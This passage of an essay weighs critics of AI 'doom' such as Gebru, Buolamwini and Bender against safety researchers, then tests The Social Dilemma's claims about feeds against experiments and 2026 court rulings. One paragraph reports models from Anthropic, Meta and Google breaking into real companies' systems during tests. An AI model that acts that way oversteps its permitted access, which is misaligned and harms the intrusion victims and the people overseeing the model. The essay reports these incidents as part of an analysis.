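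Gebru and her co-authors called powerful digital minds "imaginary", and Meredith Broussard describes general AI the same way in *Coded Bias*. Buolamwini developed the point in her memoir, *Unmasking AI* (2023), arguing that systems already known to do harm are more dangerous than hypothetical superintelligent ones because they are real. Software that wrongly identifies a suspect can put an innocent person in jail, and a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian can kill, although neither system is especially intelligent.

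In January 2024, IEEE Spectrum asked Joy Buolamwini about the risk to the human species. In Strickland's *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she said her concern was "the x-risk of being excoded", combining the safety community's shorthand for existential risk with her own word for being harmed by AI systems. She included lethal autonomous weapons, and systems that kill people slowly by keeping them from health care, housing or work. Buolamwini therefore accepts that AI can kill, but objects to the idea that it must become superintelligent before anyone treats it as an emergency.

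This position has a practical advantage, because present harm leaves evidence. An auditor can count how many darker-skinned women a product mislabels, then test the product again after the company changes it. Nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist yet, and estimates of the chance of extinction vary enormously, even among people who have studied the question for years.

Safety researchers reply that waiting for such evidence is a bad policy because the first clear case could be a catastrophe people can't recover from. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and whose work the pause letter also cited, told Reuters that it makes sense to consider "black swan events", which seem unlikely but would be disastrous. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini came to this view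 after starting as a sceptic. In 2019 he represented Google in a discussion of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution about it was unreasonable. GPT-2 hurt nobody, but Carlini now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was just too incompetent to do damage. He now thinks people were right to worry about its successors.

By late 2026, "imaginary" was a poor description of what the models could do. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The 2023 reply warned against language that "inflates the capabilities of automated systems". That warning was fair for much of the advertising of the time, but a critic who says today's systems cannot do difficult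 intellectual work is understating their capabilities.

The security incidents of 2026 also weaken the claim. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026) and The Indian Express in "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (September 2026). These intrusions had identifiable victims, so they count as present harm, and they are also the kind of behaviour that safety researchers had predicted. They don't show that extinction is likely, because a model that attacks the wrong computer during a badly configured test is still far from being able to defeat every attempt to stop it.

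Critics of the industry also have an answer to the incidents. One critic asked WIRED, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?", in a passage that Moskovitz (2026) posted on Mastodon. When a bridge falls, the critic said, people ask who built it so flimsily, not whether it was ethical or sentient. The same demand for accountability appears in the title of a Chinese interview with Gebru, 澎湃新闻's *别让“模型失控”成为企业免责的理由* (2026), which says that companies must not use a model's "loss of control" to escape liability.

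They are right about liability, since people chose to run the tests and people misconfigured them. But engineers who investigate a collapsed bridge also want to know how it failed, because the next bridge may have the same flaw. Correcting the network settings would not fix the recklessness that Anthropic found in its models. Studying why a model behaved as it did does not excuse its builder, whom a court can hold responsible without settling whether the model "decided" anything.

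### Fear as advertising

Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, made the commercial argument as soon as the pause letter came out. She called the letter a "hot mess", partly because she thought talk of doom makes AI companies seem much more powerful than they are, according to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. Three years later, she told the BBC that the companies' warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

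Gebru also sees a political motive. On 29 September 2026, executives including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused industry leaders of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while they lobbied for "self-policing and self-regulation". She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In her view, the companies want to avoid liability under existing laws. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduced a podcast with her that November by asking whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

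The argument is strongest against the companies themselves. Investors may well hear "this could end the world" as a statement about how much the product can do. As a test of sincerity, Buolamwini proposes in *Unmasking AI* that companies afraid their tools could end humanity should not release them. Harris would answer that competition prevents any one company from stopping. Competition might explain why a frightened executive carries on, but not why the same executive would resist rules that bind every competitor. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement in 2023, and the following year his company opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models.

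The same bill shows where the argument fails, because one of its co-sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about catastrophe long before companies sold chatbots, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Many of these people want a ban on superintelligence, which would be terrible for AI companies' sales. Fox Business reports that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk had backed the pause letter to slow down his competitors, and said Musk had no part in drafting it. Musk did found his own AI company that year, so it was reasonable to suspect him, but that has no bearing on Hinton or Bengio.

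A company's commercial motive is a good reason to give its warnings less weight and to check who benefits from the rules it proposes, but it is not evidence about the risk itself. A drug company that warned of an epidemic would profit from the fear whether or not the epidemic was real.

### Attention, money and who gets asked

Mitchell told Reuters in response to the pause letter, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." A few weeks later, on 8 May 2023, the media campaign group Free Press published a letter in which sixteen women and nonbinary experts, many of them from the Global South, complained about whom journalists and politicians consult. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) says they criticised the media for relying on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain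 the harms of AI. They thought others treated their concerns as negligible because they spoke of "real and present danger and not science fiction". They also objected to former technology executives who become "fly-by-night activists" after profiting from the systems they built, a complaint Maria Farrell had already made about prodigal insiders.

That August, Bender and DAIR's Alex Hanna listed in Scientific American some of the harms they thought the public was missing: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and AI in warfare. She argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves no room to discuss data centres or warfare, while executives grow very rich.

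In *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini argues that when people rank hypothetical dangers above existing ones, money and legislators' attention go to the hypothetical ones. Legislators do have limited time, and a committee hearing on rogue machines takes up time that could go to face recognition. Deborah Raji, who had tested Amazon's software with Buolamwini, attended a closed Senate forum with the heads of the big AI companies in September 2023. She then wrote an essay for The Atlantic titled "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future".

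The Future of Life Institute denied that it was indifferent to present harm. In its published answers to questions about the pause letter, it listed discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and the concentration of economic power, and thanked the scholars who work on them. Gebru and her co-authors also overstated their case when they replied that the letter dealt with none of the continuing harms. The letter's signatories ask whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and take over all jobs, and they call for liability for harm that AI causes. But the letter barely touches on discrimination and does not mention the workers who label data and filter images.

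Some of the researchers whose work the letter cited did not accept the choice between present and future harms. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued that AI already in use could worsen existential risks by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared a 2023 statement against AI harms that Gebru had signed. VentureBeat reports that Nelson then cited her own working group's view that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention". The *Position Paper* from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, accepts long-term risks as serious but warns that debates about superintelligence distract from governing models already in use.

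Critics who say that work on catastrophic risk takes money from work on present harms rarely show where the money would otherwise go. Effective altruists fund much of the research on catastrophic risk, and if they stopped, they might give the money to malaria prevention or pandemic defence rather than to audits of face recognition. The claim about attention is easier to test, and researchers have run experiments on whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about bias.

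### TESCREAL and Ghost in the Machine

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the argument about intellectual roots in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, an April 2024 paper. Torres was once a longtermist, someone who holds that improving the very distant future is a key moral priority today. Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026) spells out the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope in different ways that technology will let people overcome their biological limits, build minds greater than their own or spread through space. Rationalism here means the online community around Yudkowsky, whose members try to reason more clearly.

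Gebru and Torres contend that these movements share members, donors and a vision of a utopia brought about by superior intelligence. They trace this vision to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. They argue that eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence survives among those who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that enthusiasts and pessimists belong to the same tradition because both expect AGI to decide humanity's fate. By May 2026 Gebru thought the pessimists' ideas had reached the American left, and she criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for adopting them.

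Some of the history is hard to dismiss. Bostrom, whose book did more than any other to spread the fear of superintelligence, apologised in January 2023 for a racist e-mail he had written in 1996. It is also true that longtermist arithmetic can make present suffering look trivial. Suppose that the future could hold 10 trillion people, and that some project would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million:

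10,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000,000 expected lives

Hardly any programme for people alive today could compete with that, and the result rests on two numbers that nobody knows.

But people can worry about extinction without any of this. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, without counting any future people. The 1 per cent is also a guess, and critics can dispute it, but they would be back to arguing about evidence. The worry also predates every movement in the acronym except transhumanism and cosmism. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines eventually to take control. Members of the seven movements also disagree about what to do, since some want to build AGI quickly and others want governments to forbid it.

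The paper's best argument is about safety testing and doesn't depend on ancestry. Gebru and Torres point out that engineers test a product against a defined use, and that AGI has none, so nobody can test it properly for safety. They recommend building systems for specific tasks instead. Many safety researchers would accept the premise, because their own tests of general models so often miss things. Gebru has continued in this direction in an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) on "frugal AI", meaning systems that need little data and computing power.

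Valerie Veatch presents the historical argument in her documentary *Ghost in the Machine*. It premiered at Sundance on 26 January 2026, a day before *The AI Doc*, and runs 110 minutes, according to Adams (2026) in *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary*. Veatch paid for the film herself and recorded interviews over Zoom, anlen and Cizek report in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in 'Ghost in the Machine'*. It appeared in Sundance's NEXT section, which is separate from the main documentary competition. Besides Bender, the speakers include historians, philosophers and computer scientists.

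Veatch starts by asking what it means to be intelligent. She traces the measurement of intelligence from researchers who designed it to favour white people through to Silicon Valley. Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost in the Machine' draws a damning line* finds this methodical and persuasive, and reports her conclusion that the "techno-fascism" of men like Musk and Peter Thiel is a product of the industry's origins. Her argument has a basis in history. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation. William Shockley, who brought the silicon semiconductor business to the valley, spent his later years campaigning for eugenics.

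Still, people can use a method for purposes its inventor didn't share. Auditors use statistics too, and *Gender Shades* used them to expose the kind of discrimination that Galton's followers defended. The history is a good reason to ask what a company means by "intelligence" and whom its tests leave out, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

Ms. Magazine's *The Masculinist and Eugenicist Origins of AI Are Writ Large* (2026) calls the film fast-paced and captivating, and Thornwood's *Emily M. Bender featured in the new documentary Ghost in the Machine* (2026) notes that the Seattle International Film Festival also selected it. InSession Film's *'Ghost in the Machine' is Already Behind the Times* (2026) criticizes it as already out of date, much as TheWrap said of *The AI Doc*. This criticism matters less for a film about the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, except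 where Veatch's speakers judge what current systems can do.

### After Coded Bias

Buolamwini has kept working on the subject of *Coded Bias*. She marked the film's fifth anniversary with a year-long tour of six continents, including screenings in Nairobi and Oxford, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Concludes Global 'Coded Bias' World Tour* (2026). Her Algorithmic Justice League has asked the NFL to stop using face recognition in stadiums, and it campaigns for writers whose work AI companies take without permission. Its largest recent effort concerns the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which has been extending face scans to more than 430 American airports. Travellers may refuse a scan, but 56 per cent of respondents to the League's survey said they had seen no information about opting out, according to the Institute's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL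 Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology*. People who answer a campaign's survey may be unusually worried about the scans, but that would not obviously make them less likely to notice a sign.

Gebru's institute, DAIR, has published research on refugees who do poorly paid work for AI companies and on how much pay workers lose through surveillance by apps and cameras. Gebru has also written *The View from Somewhere*, a forthcoming memoir and manifesto, according to Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru*. In *More than a Glitch* (2023), Broussard argues that bias in software usually reflects how a society works, so engineers cannot patch it like an ordinary bug. Silkie Carlo still runs Big Brother Watch. In 2024 she and Shaun Thompson began a legal challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of live face recognition. Thompson is a youth worker whom London police had stopped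 after a false match.

O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, has advised Colorado's insurance regulator on how insurers should test their algorithms for racial bias. An auditor helps a company keep using a system, whereas Carlo wants the police to stop using theirs altogether.

Raji's work has come closest to frontier AI. Much of it is about who should be allowed to audit a system and what happens when the audit finds something. With Buolamwini and others, she proposed paying outsiders who discover algorithmic harms, as software companies already pay people who report security flaws. She and Roel Dobbe also wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which compares the safety community's engineering agenda with real failures of deployed systems. They found the agenda's vocabulary useful but too narrow, because it leaves out the institutions around the software. In 2024 she joined the writing group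 of the international scientific report on advanced AI safety that Bengio chairs, which covers both bias and loss of control. Raji has brought an auditor's approach to the models Harris worries about, but she has not adopted his view of the future.

Kantayya moved in the other direction, towards the subject of *The Social Dilemma*. Her *TikTok, Boom.* (2022) includes Feroza Aziz, a teenager whose account TikTok suspended after she disguised a video about China's treatment of Uyghurs as a make-up tutorial. According to Pondering AI's *Beyond Bias in AI with Shalini Kantayya*, Kantayya thinks that focusing only on fairness and bias is not enough, and fears that people will surrender their autonomy to systems that are not intelligent at all. Harris also wants people to keep the power to decide, but he fears they will lose it to systems that are too intelligent.

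The two sides have talked publicly since at least 8 April 2021, when Kantayya was a guest on Harris and Raskin's podcast. Center for Humane Technology's *Coded Bias with Shalini Kantayya* (2021) presents the film as a guide to threats to civil rights. Buolamwini was a guest in October 2023, after the Center had turned to frontier AI. In Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), she challenges technology leaders who promote "alignment", the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and calls some companies hypocritical about bias. The Center also had to correct Raskin's statement in the episode that Sam Altman expected superintelligence in four years, because Altman had said ten.

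The Center and the Algorithmic Justice League have since both supported Megan Garcia. The Center advised her lawyers in her case against Character.AI, and the League then gave her its first Global AI Justice Award, which came with $5,000, in February 2026.

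## Do recommender systems cause the harms The Social Dilemma shows?

In warning about frontier AI, Harris assumes that social media feeds have already done great damage. *The Social Dilemma* presents that damage mainly as political division, radicalisation and distress among teenagers, and blames software that ranks posts by predicted engagement. Facebook rejected this account a few weeks after the Netflix release. Researchers have since tested the claims about all three harms, in some cases with tens of thousands of users.

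### The defence

Facebook complained in *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020) that the film made the company a scapegoat for difficult social problems and included nobody who still worked in the industry. It then answered Orlowski under seven headings.

Facebook responded to the charge of addiction by writing that its feed teams had no incentive to increase the time people spent on its products. As proof, it cited its 2018 ranking change, which reduced use by 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of the 1.4 billion people who then used Facebook daily. Its own researchers later found that the same change rewarded outrage. Orlowski said the word "addiction" was "not the point", according to TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc ‘The Social Dilemma’ for ‘Distorted View’*. He was concerned that companies had designed the apps to bring people back.

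Facebook defended its algorithms by saying that dating apps, Amazon and Uber use them too, and that Netflix used one to decide whom to show *The Social Dilemma*. In its sections on advertising and data, it also denied selling personal information. The film doesn't accuse Facebook of that, and one speaker even says giving the data away would be against the company's interests.

Facebook listed its efforts on elections and misinformation since 2016, including more than 100 networks of fake accounts removed and more than 70 fact-checking partners. It had also taken down 22 million pieces of hate speech in three months, finding over 94 per cent of them before anyone complained. But that percentage covers only the posts Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up. In 2021 the former employee Frances Haugen leaked documents that included an internal estimate that the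 company might act on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech.

Facebook's best argument was that polarization had existed long before Facebook did. Independent research gave this some support. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet Use Is Not Associated with Faster Growth in Political Polarization*, found that polarization had grown most among older Americans, who used social media least. The same economists later found that over four decades, hostility between parties had risen faster in the United States than in eleven other rich countries, where people also use Facebook, and had fallen in some of them, such as Germany and Sweden.

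Some psychologists thought the case about teenagers confused correlation with cause. A year before the premiere, *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 young people and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in their well-being. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has argued that where researchers do find a link over time, it is often because teenagers who are already unhappy turn to social media more.

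None of this rules out harm from the feeds. Social media may have changed the television channels older Americans watch and the politicians they vote for, and a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. But it does mean that a rising line on a graph, which is much of what the film offers, is not enough to show that feeds cause harm, and experiments are better evidence.

### Political division

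The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. From late September to late December, they showed some consenting users the newest posts first and left the others with the usual ranked feed. The samples were 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram.

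People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms, which fits the film's account. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political attitudes, their knowledge and their feelings about the other party were about the same as everyone else's. Two related Facebook experiments, which Andy Guess discussed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, did not change attitudes either. One showed people less content from like-minded sources, and the other removed reshared posts.

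Bagchi and colleagues objected in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Facebook's ranked feed was not working as usual during the experiment. Around election day the company turned on dozens of emergency measures against misinformation, and it kept many of them until the following March. Bagchi and colleagues calculated that views of untrustworthy news fell by at least 24 per cent. About half of the experiment therefore compared a newest-first feed with a ranked one that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Guess and his colleagues stood by their results, which describe the feed people had at the time. But the objection is a good one, because the film is about the ordinary feed, and the experiment may have made ordinary ranking look more harmless than it is.

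In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied X without the company's help. In February 2023, they asked about 800 users to judge tweets that the engagement ranking had picked for them and tweets from a newest-first feed. Of the political tweets that the ranking picked, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent were hostile to the other side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the newest-first feed. Users said the political tweets picked by the ranking made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those tweets to the political tweets in the newest-first feed.

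The researchers also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Hostility fell, but users saw less from the other political side. The study is evidence for the film's claim that engagement is a poor measure of what people want, although users slightly preferred the tweets ranked by engagement when non-political ones were included.

*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of moving only the hostile posts in people's X feeds. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing contempt for the other party or for democratic rules. For ten days, the extension moved those posts up or down. Seeing fewer of them made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point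 scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. Two points is a small change for one person, but Americans' feelings had shifted by about that much in three years.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's ranked feed or its newest-first feed. About a quarter had already been using the newest-first feed, so the researchers could study the effects of switching ranking on as well as off.

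Switching the ranking on moved people's political views to the right. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all the questions on policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range past about 5 per cent of other users. Switching the ranking off changed none of these views. That group was three times as large, so a small sample alone does not explain the lack of a detected effect.

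The researchers think the explanation is whom people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People new to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing after the ranking was turned off. That could also explain the null result on Facebook, where everyone in the experiment had used a ranked feed for years. However, Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference could arise because people who choose a newest-first feed differ from other users in ways the study could not measure.

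In the X experiment, switching the feed in either direction had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility between parties. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can persuade people, but it does not show that the feed divides them. Piccardi and his colleagues did change hostility, probably because they moved only hostile posts. A newest-first feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook it reduced incivility but showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. The platforms also differ in that people go to X for politics, while most of what people see on Facebook isn't political.

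All these experiments are limited because they change the feeds of a few thousand people while politicians and publishers keep writing for everyone else's. According to internal Facebook documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, European political parties told the company that its 2018 ranking change had pushed them towards more negative posts. If a feed makes politicians nastier, their nastiness also reaches people who have a newest-first feed or no account, so an experiment that compares users with one another won't detect the effect.

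### Radicalisation, and Ben

Most of the research on whether recommendations lead people like Ben to extremism is about YouTube, Guillaume Chaslot's old employer.

In January 2020, the month the film premiered, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues presented *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* at a conference. They traced people who commented on 349 channels and found that many had first commented on videos by fairly mild critics of progressive politics and later on white nationalist videos. These people moved in the direction the film describes, but the study does not establish that YouTube's software moved them. When the researchers followed recommendations from the milder channels, they rarely reached the most extreme videos.

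Browsing records suggest that people watch extremist videos on YouTube mostly for reasons other than its recommendations. *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2021) used the records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Few of them watched far-right videos. Those who did tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web, and often reached the videos from outside YouTube. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,181 people in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial or gender resentment and often subscribed to the channels. YouTube seldom recommended such videos to anyone else.

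YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, so records from 2020 cannot show what it did before then, including the years before Chaslot left in 2013. But most of Hosseinmardi's data comes from before the change, and it doesn't support a large role for recommendations either.

Audits with automated accounts have had more mixed results. Haroon and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System*, trained 100,000 such accounts on videos of different political leanings. Recommendations became more extreme as the accounts followed them, especially for accounts trained on right-wing videos. At most 2.5 per cent of recommendations led to extremist or conspiracy channels, though more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one. In a 2024 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, automated accounts first copied a real person's viewing,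 then either kept copying that person or followed the recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos, so the people had been choosing more partisan material than the software would have given them.

Automated accounts have no opinions to change, so Liu and colleagues studied people instead. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and showed nearly 9,000 people either balanced or slanted recommendations. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025), they reported that slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. The study tested one brief session, whereas Ben in *The Social Dilemma* is exposed to his feed for much longer.

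Facebook's record looks worse than YouTube's. In 2019 one of its researchers opened an account for "Carol Smith", an invented conservative mother from North Carolina, and within days Facebook was recommending groups about the QAnon conspiracy theory. That fits Renée DiResta's account in the film and the company's leaked finding about how people joined extremist groups.

Users like Ben may also be too rare for these studies to find. If recommendations turned one user in 100,000 into an extremist, that would be 20,000 people among two billion users, more than enough to matter. But a study of 1,181 people would probably include none of them, and a study of 300,000 would include about three. The research rules out Ben as a typical user, but not the possibility that some users are like him.

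### Teenage mental health

The graphs in the film are broadly accurate. Haidt's 189 per cent rise in self-harm among preteen girls matches a 2017 study by Mercado and colleagues, *Trends in Emergency Department Visits for Nonfatal Self-Inflicted Injuries*, in which the rate for girls aged 10 to 14 rose from about 110 per 100,000 in 2009 to about 318 in 2015. But Haidt calls these emergency department visits hospital admissions, which are rarer and usually more serious. Some of the increase may also come from better detection. Corredor-Waldron and Currie attributed much of the rise in suicide-related visits at New Jersey hospitals to wider screening of teenagers and new rules for recording diagnoses.

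Those changes cannot explain the deaths. The suicide rate among American girls aged 15 to 19 was about 5 per 100,000 in 2015, up from an average of about 3 in the previous decade, which fits Haidt's figure of 70 per cent. The film gives only percentages, so viewers don't learn that the rise amounts to about two more deaths a year per 100,000 girls. It also leaves out that the rate for boys of the same age was nearly three times as high and had risen by about a third since 2007, and that adult suicide was rising too.

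More recent figures fit the film's explanation less well. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the share of teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8 per cent in 2021 to 15.4 per cent in 2024. Nothing suggests that teenagers were giving up social media in those years. The end of the pandemic probably contributed to the fall.

Besides timing, Haidt often cites *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), in which Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times from 2004. When a college gained access, its students' mental health worsened by about a fifth as much as a person's does after losing a job. This is some of the best evidence that social media can harm young people, but it fits poorly with *The Social Dilemma*'s focus on recommender systems, because most of those colleges got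 Facebook before it had a News Feed. The economists thought the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with one another, which can happen without a recommender system.

In experiments, people who stop using social media benefit slightly. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues studied about 35,000 people and paid some of them to stay off one of the platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. Either gain would move an average person past about 2 per cent of other people. For women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, the gain was about 0.11 standard deviations. According to court filings that became public in November 2025, Meta's researchers had run a smaller test in which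 people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta says the test's method was flawed.

All the participants in these deactivation experiments were adults, and nobody yet has comparable results for children. Orben is helping to lead a trial in Bradford, England, that is meant to fill this gap by limiting the social media use of several thousand pupils. In 2025, two large studies that had followed children over time reached conflicting conclusions. Nagata and colleagues studied nearly 12,000 American children and found that an increase in a child's social media use preceded an increase in depressive symptoms, but not the reverse. Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester and found no sign that heavier use led to later symptoms.

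Reviewers have not settled the argument either. In a 2025 consensus statement, Capraro and more than 100 other researchers judged 26 claims about phones, social media and adolescents. They largely agreed that heavy use can reduce teenagers' sleep, but described much of the evidence on other harms as correlational and the evidence for specific policies as preliminary. Haidt and Zachary Rausch make a stronger claim in the *World Happiness Report* for 2026. They argue that social media is not safe for children and, as a separate claim, that it caused the rise in mental illness after 2010.

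Their distinction is useful, because a product can be unsafe without explaining a national trend. Sexual extortion and bullying through an app hurt a child whatever the app's average effect. But Haidt and his critics argue mostly about social media as a whole, while the film blames the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues tested ranking by itself and found no significant effect on users' well-being. Their participants were about 50 years old on average, so the result is weak evidence about a 12-year-old girl. Nobody has published an equally good experiment on teenagers. In the film, a remark about her ears hurts Isla, and it could have reached her just as easily in a newest-first feed.

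### What the courts decided

In March 2026 two American juries found against Meta within a day of each other. In the Los Angeles case, a young woman known as Kaley G.M. said the design of Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. The damages came to $6 million.

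Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube was not a social media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta also argued that the woman had been addicted to what other people posted, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Section 230 is the American law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta appealed in July and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

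That was one of a few test cases meant to guide thousands of others. The next plaintiff, a boy from Florida, dropped his claims against Meta days before his trial. Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* (2026) lists more trials for later in 2026 and for 2027.

In New Mexico's case, which concerned the whole state, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken consumer protection law and imposed a $375 million penalty. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury and ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis, according to Hendrix's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (2026). His ruling came closest to the film's thesis, but he refused to order changes to the software the film blames. He left infinite scroll and autoplay to lawmakers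 and refused to order a redesign of the recommendation algorithms, as PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports. Meta has appealed against the jury's verdict and said it would also appeal against the judge's ruling.

The biggest case was settled before a jury could decide it. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta agreed, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, to pay 47 states about $17 billion over ten years, limit children's daily use, and turn off their notifications during school hours. A judge approved the deal on 26 August. Meta denied all liability in the deal (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial is risky even if it is in the right, and Meta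 had told the court that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion.

The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether two companies were careless and whether that carelessness contributed substantially to one woman's troubles. Their answer can be right even if the average effect on users is zero, so these outcomes should not be read as a scientific finding about feeds. If 10,000 of a million teenagers were each harmed by a full standard deviation, and the other 990,000 became happier by a hundredth of one, the average effect would be almost zero, but the 10,000 would still have a good claim.

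Juries also judge a product as a whole. The plaintiffs' case included notifications, autoplay and endless scrolling, so the verdict cannot show how much harm the ranking did. The New Mexico jury was applying a law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, which a company can break regardless of its product's average effect. Judge Biedscheid made a finding about a whole population, so his ruling deserves more weight here than either jury's verdict. But a judge in a civil case only has to find something more likely than not, and he was choosing between the same experts who disagree outside court.

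### How far the film was right

The film was partly right about political division. Engagement ranking on X favored angrier and more hostile political posts, and feeds full of such posts make people dislike their political opponents a little more. There is still only a weak case that feeds are a main cause of polarization, let alone a step towards the civil war Tim Kendall warns of in the film.

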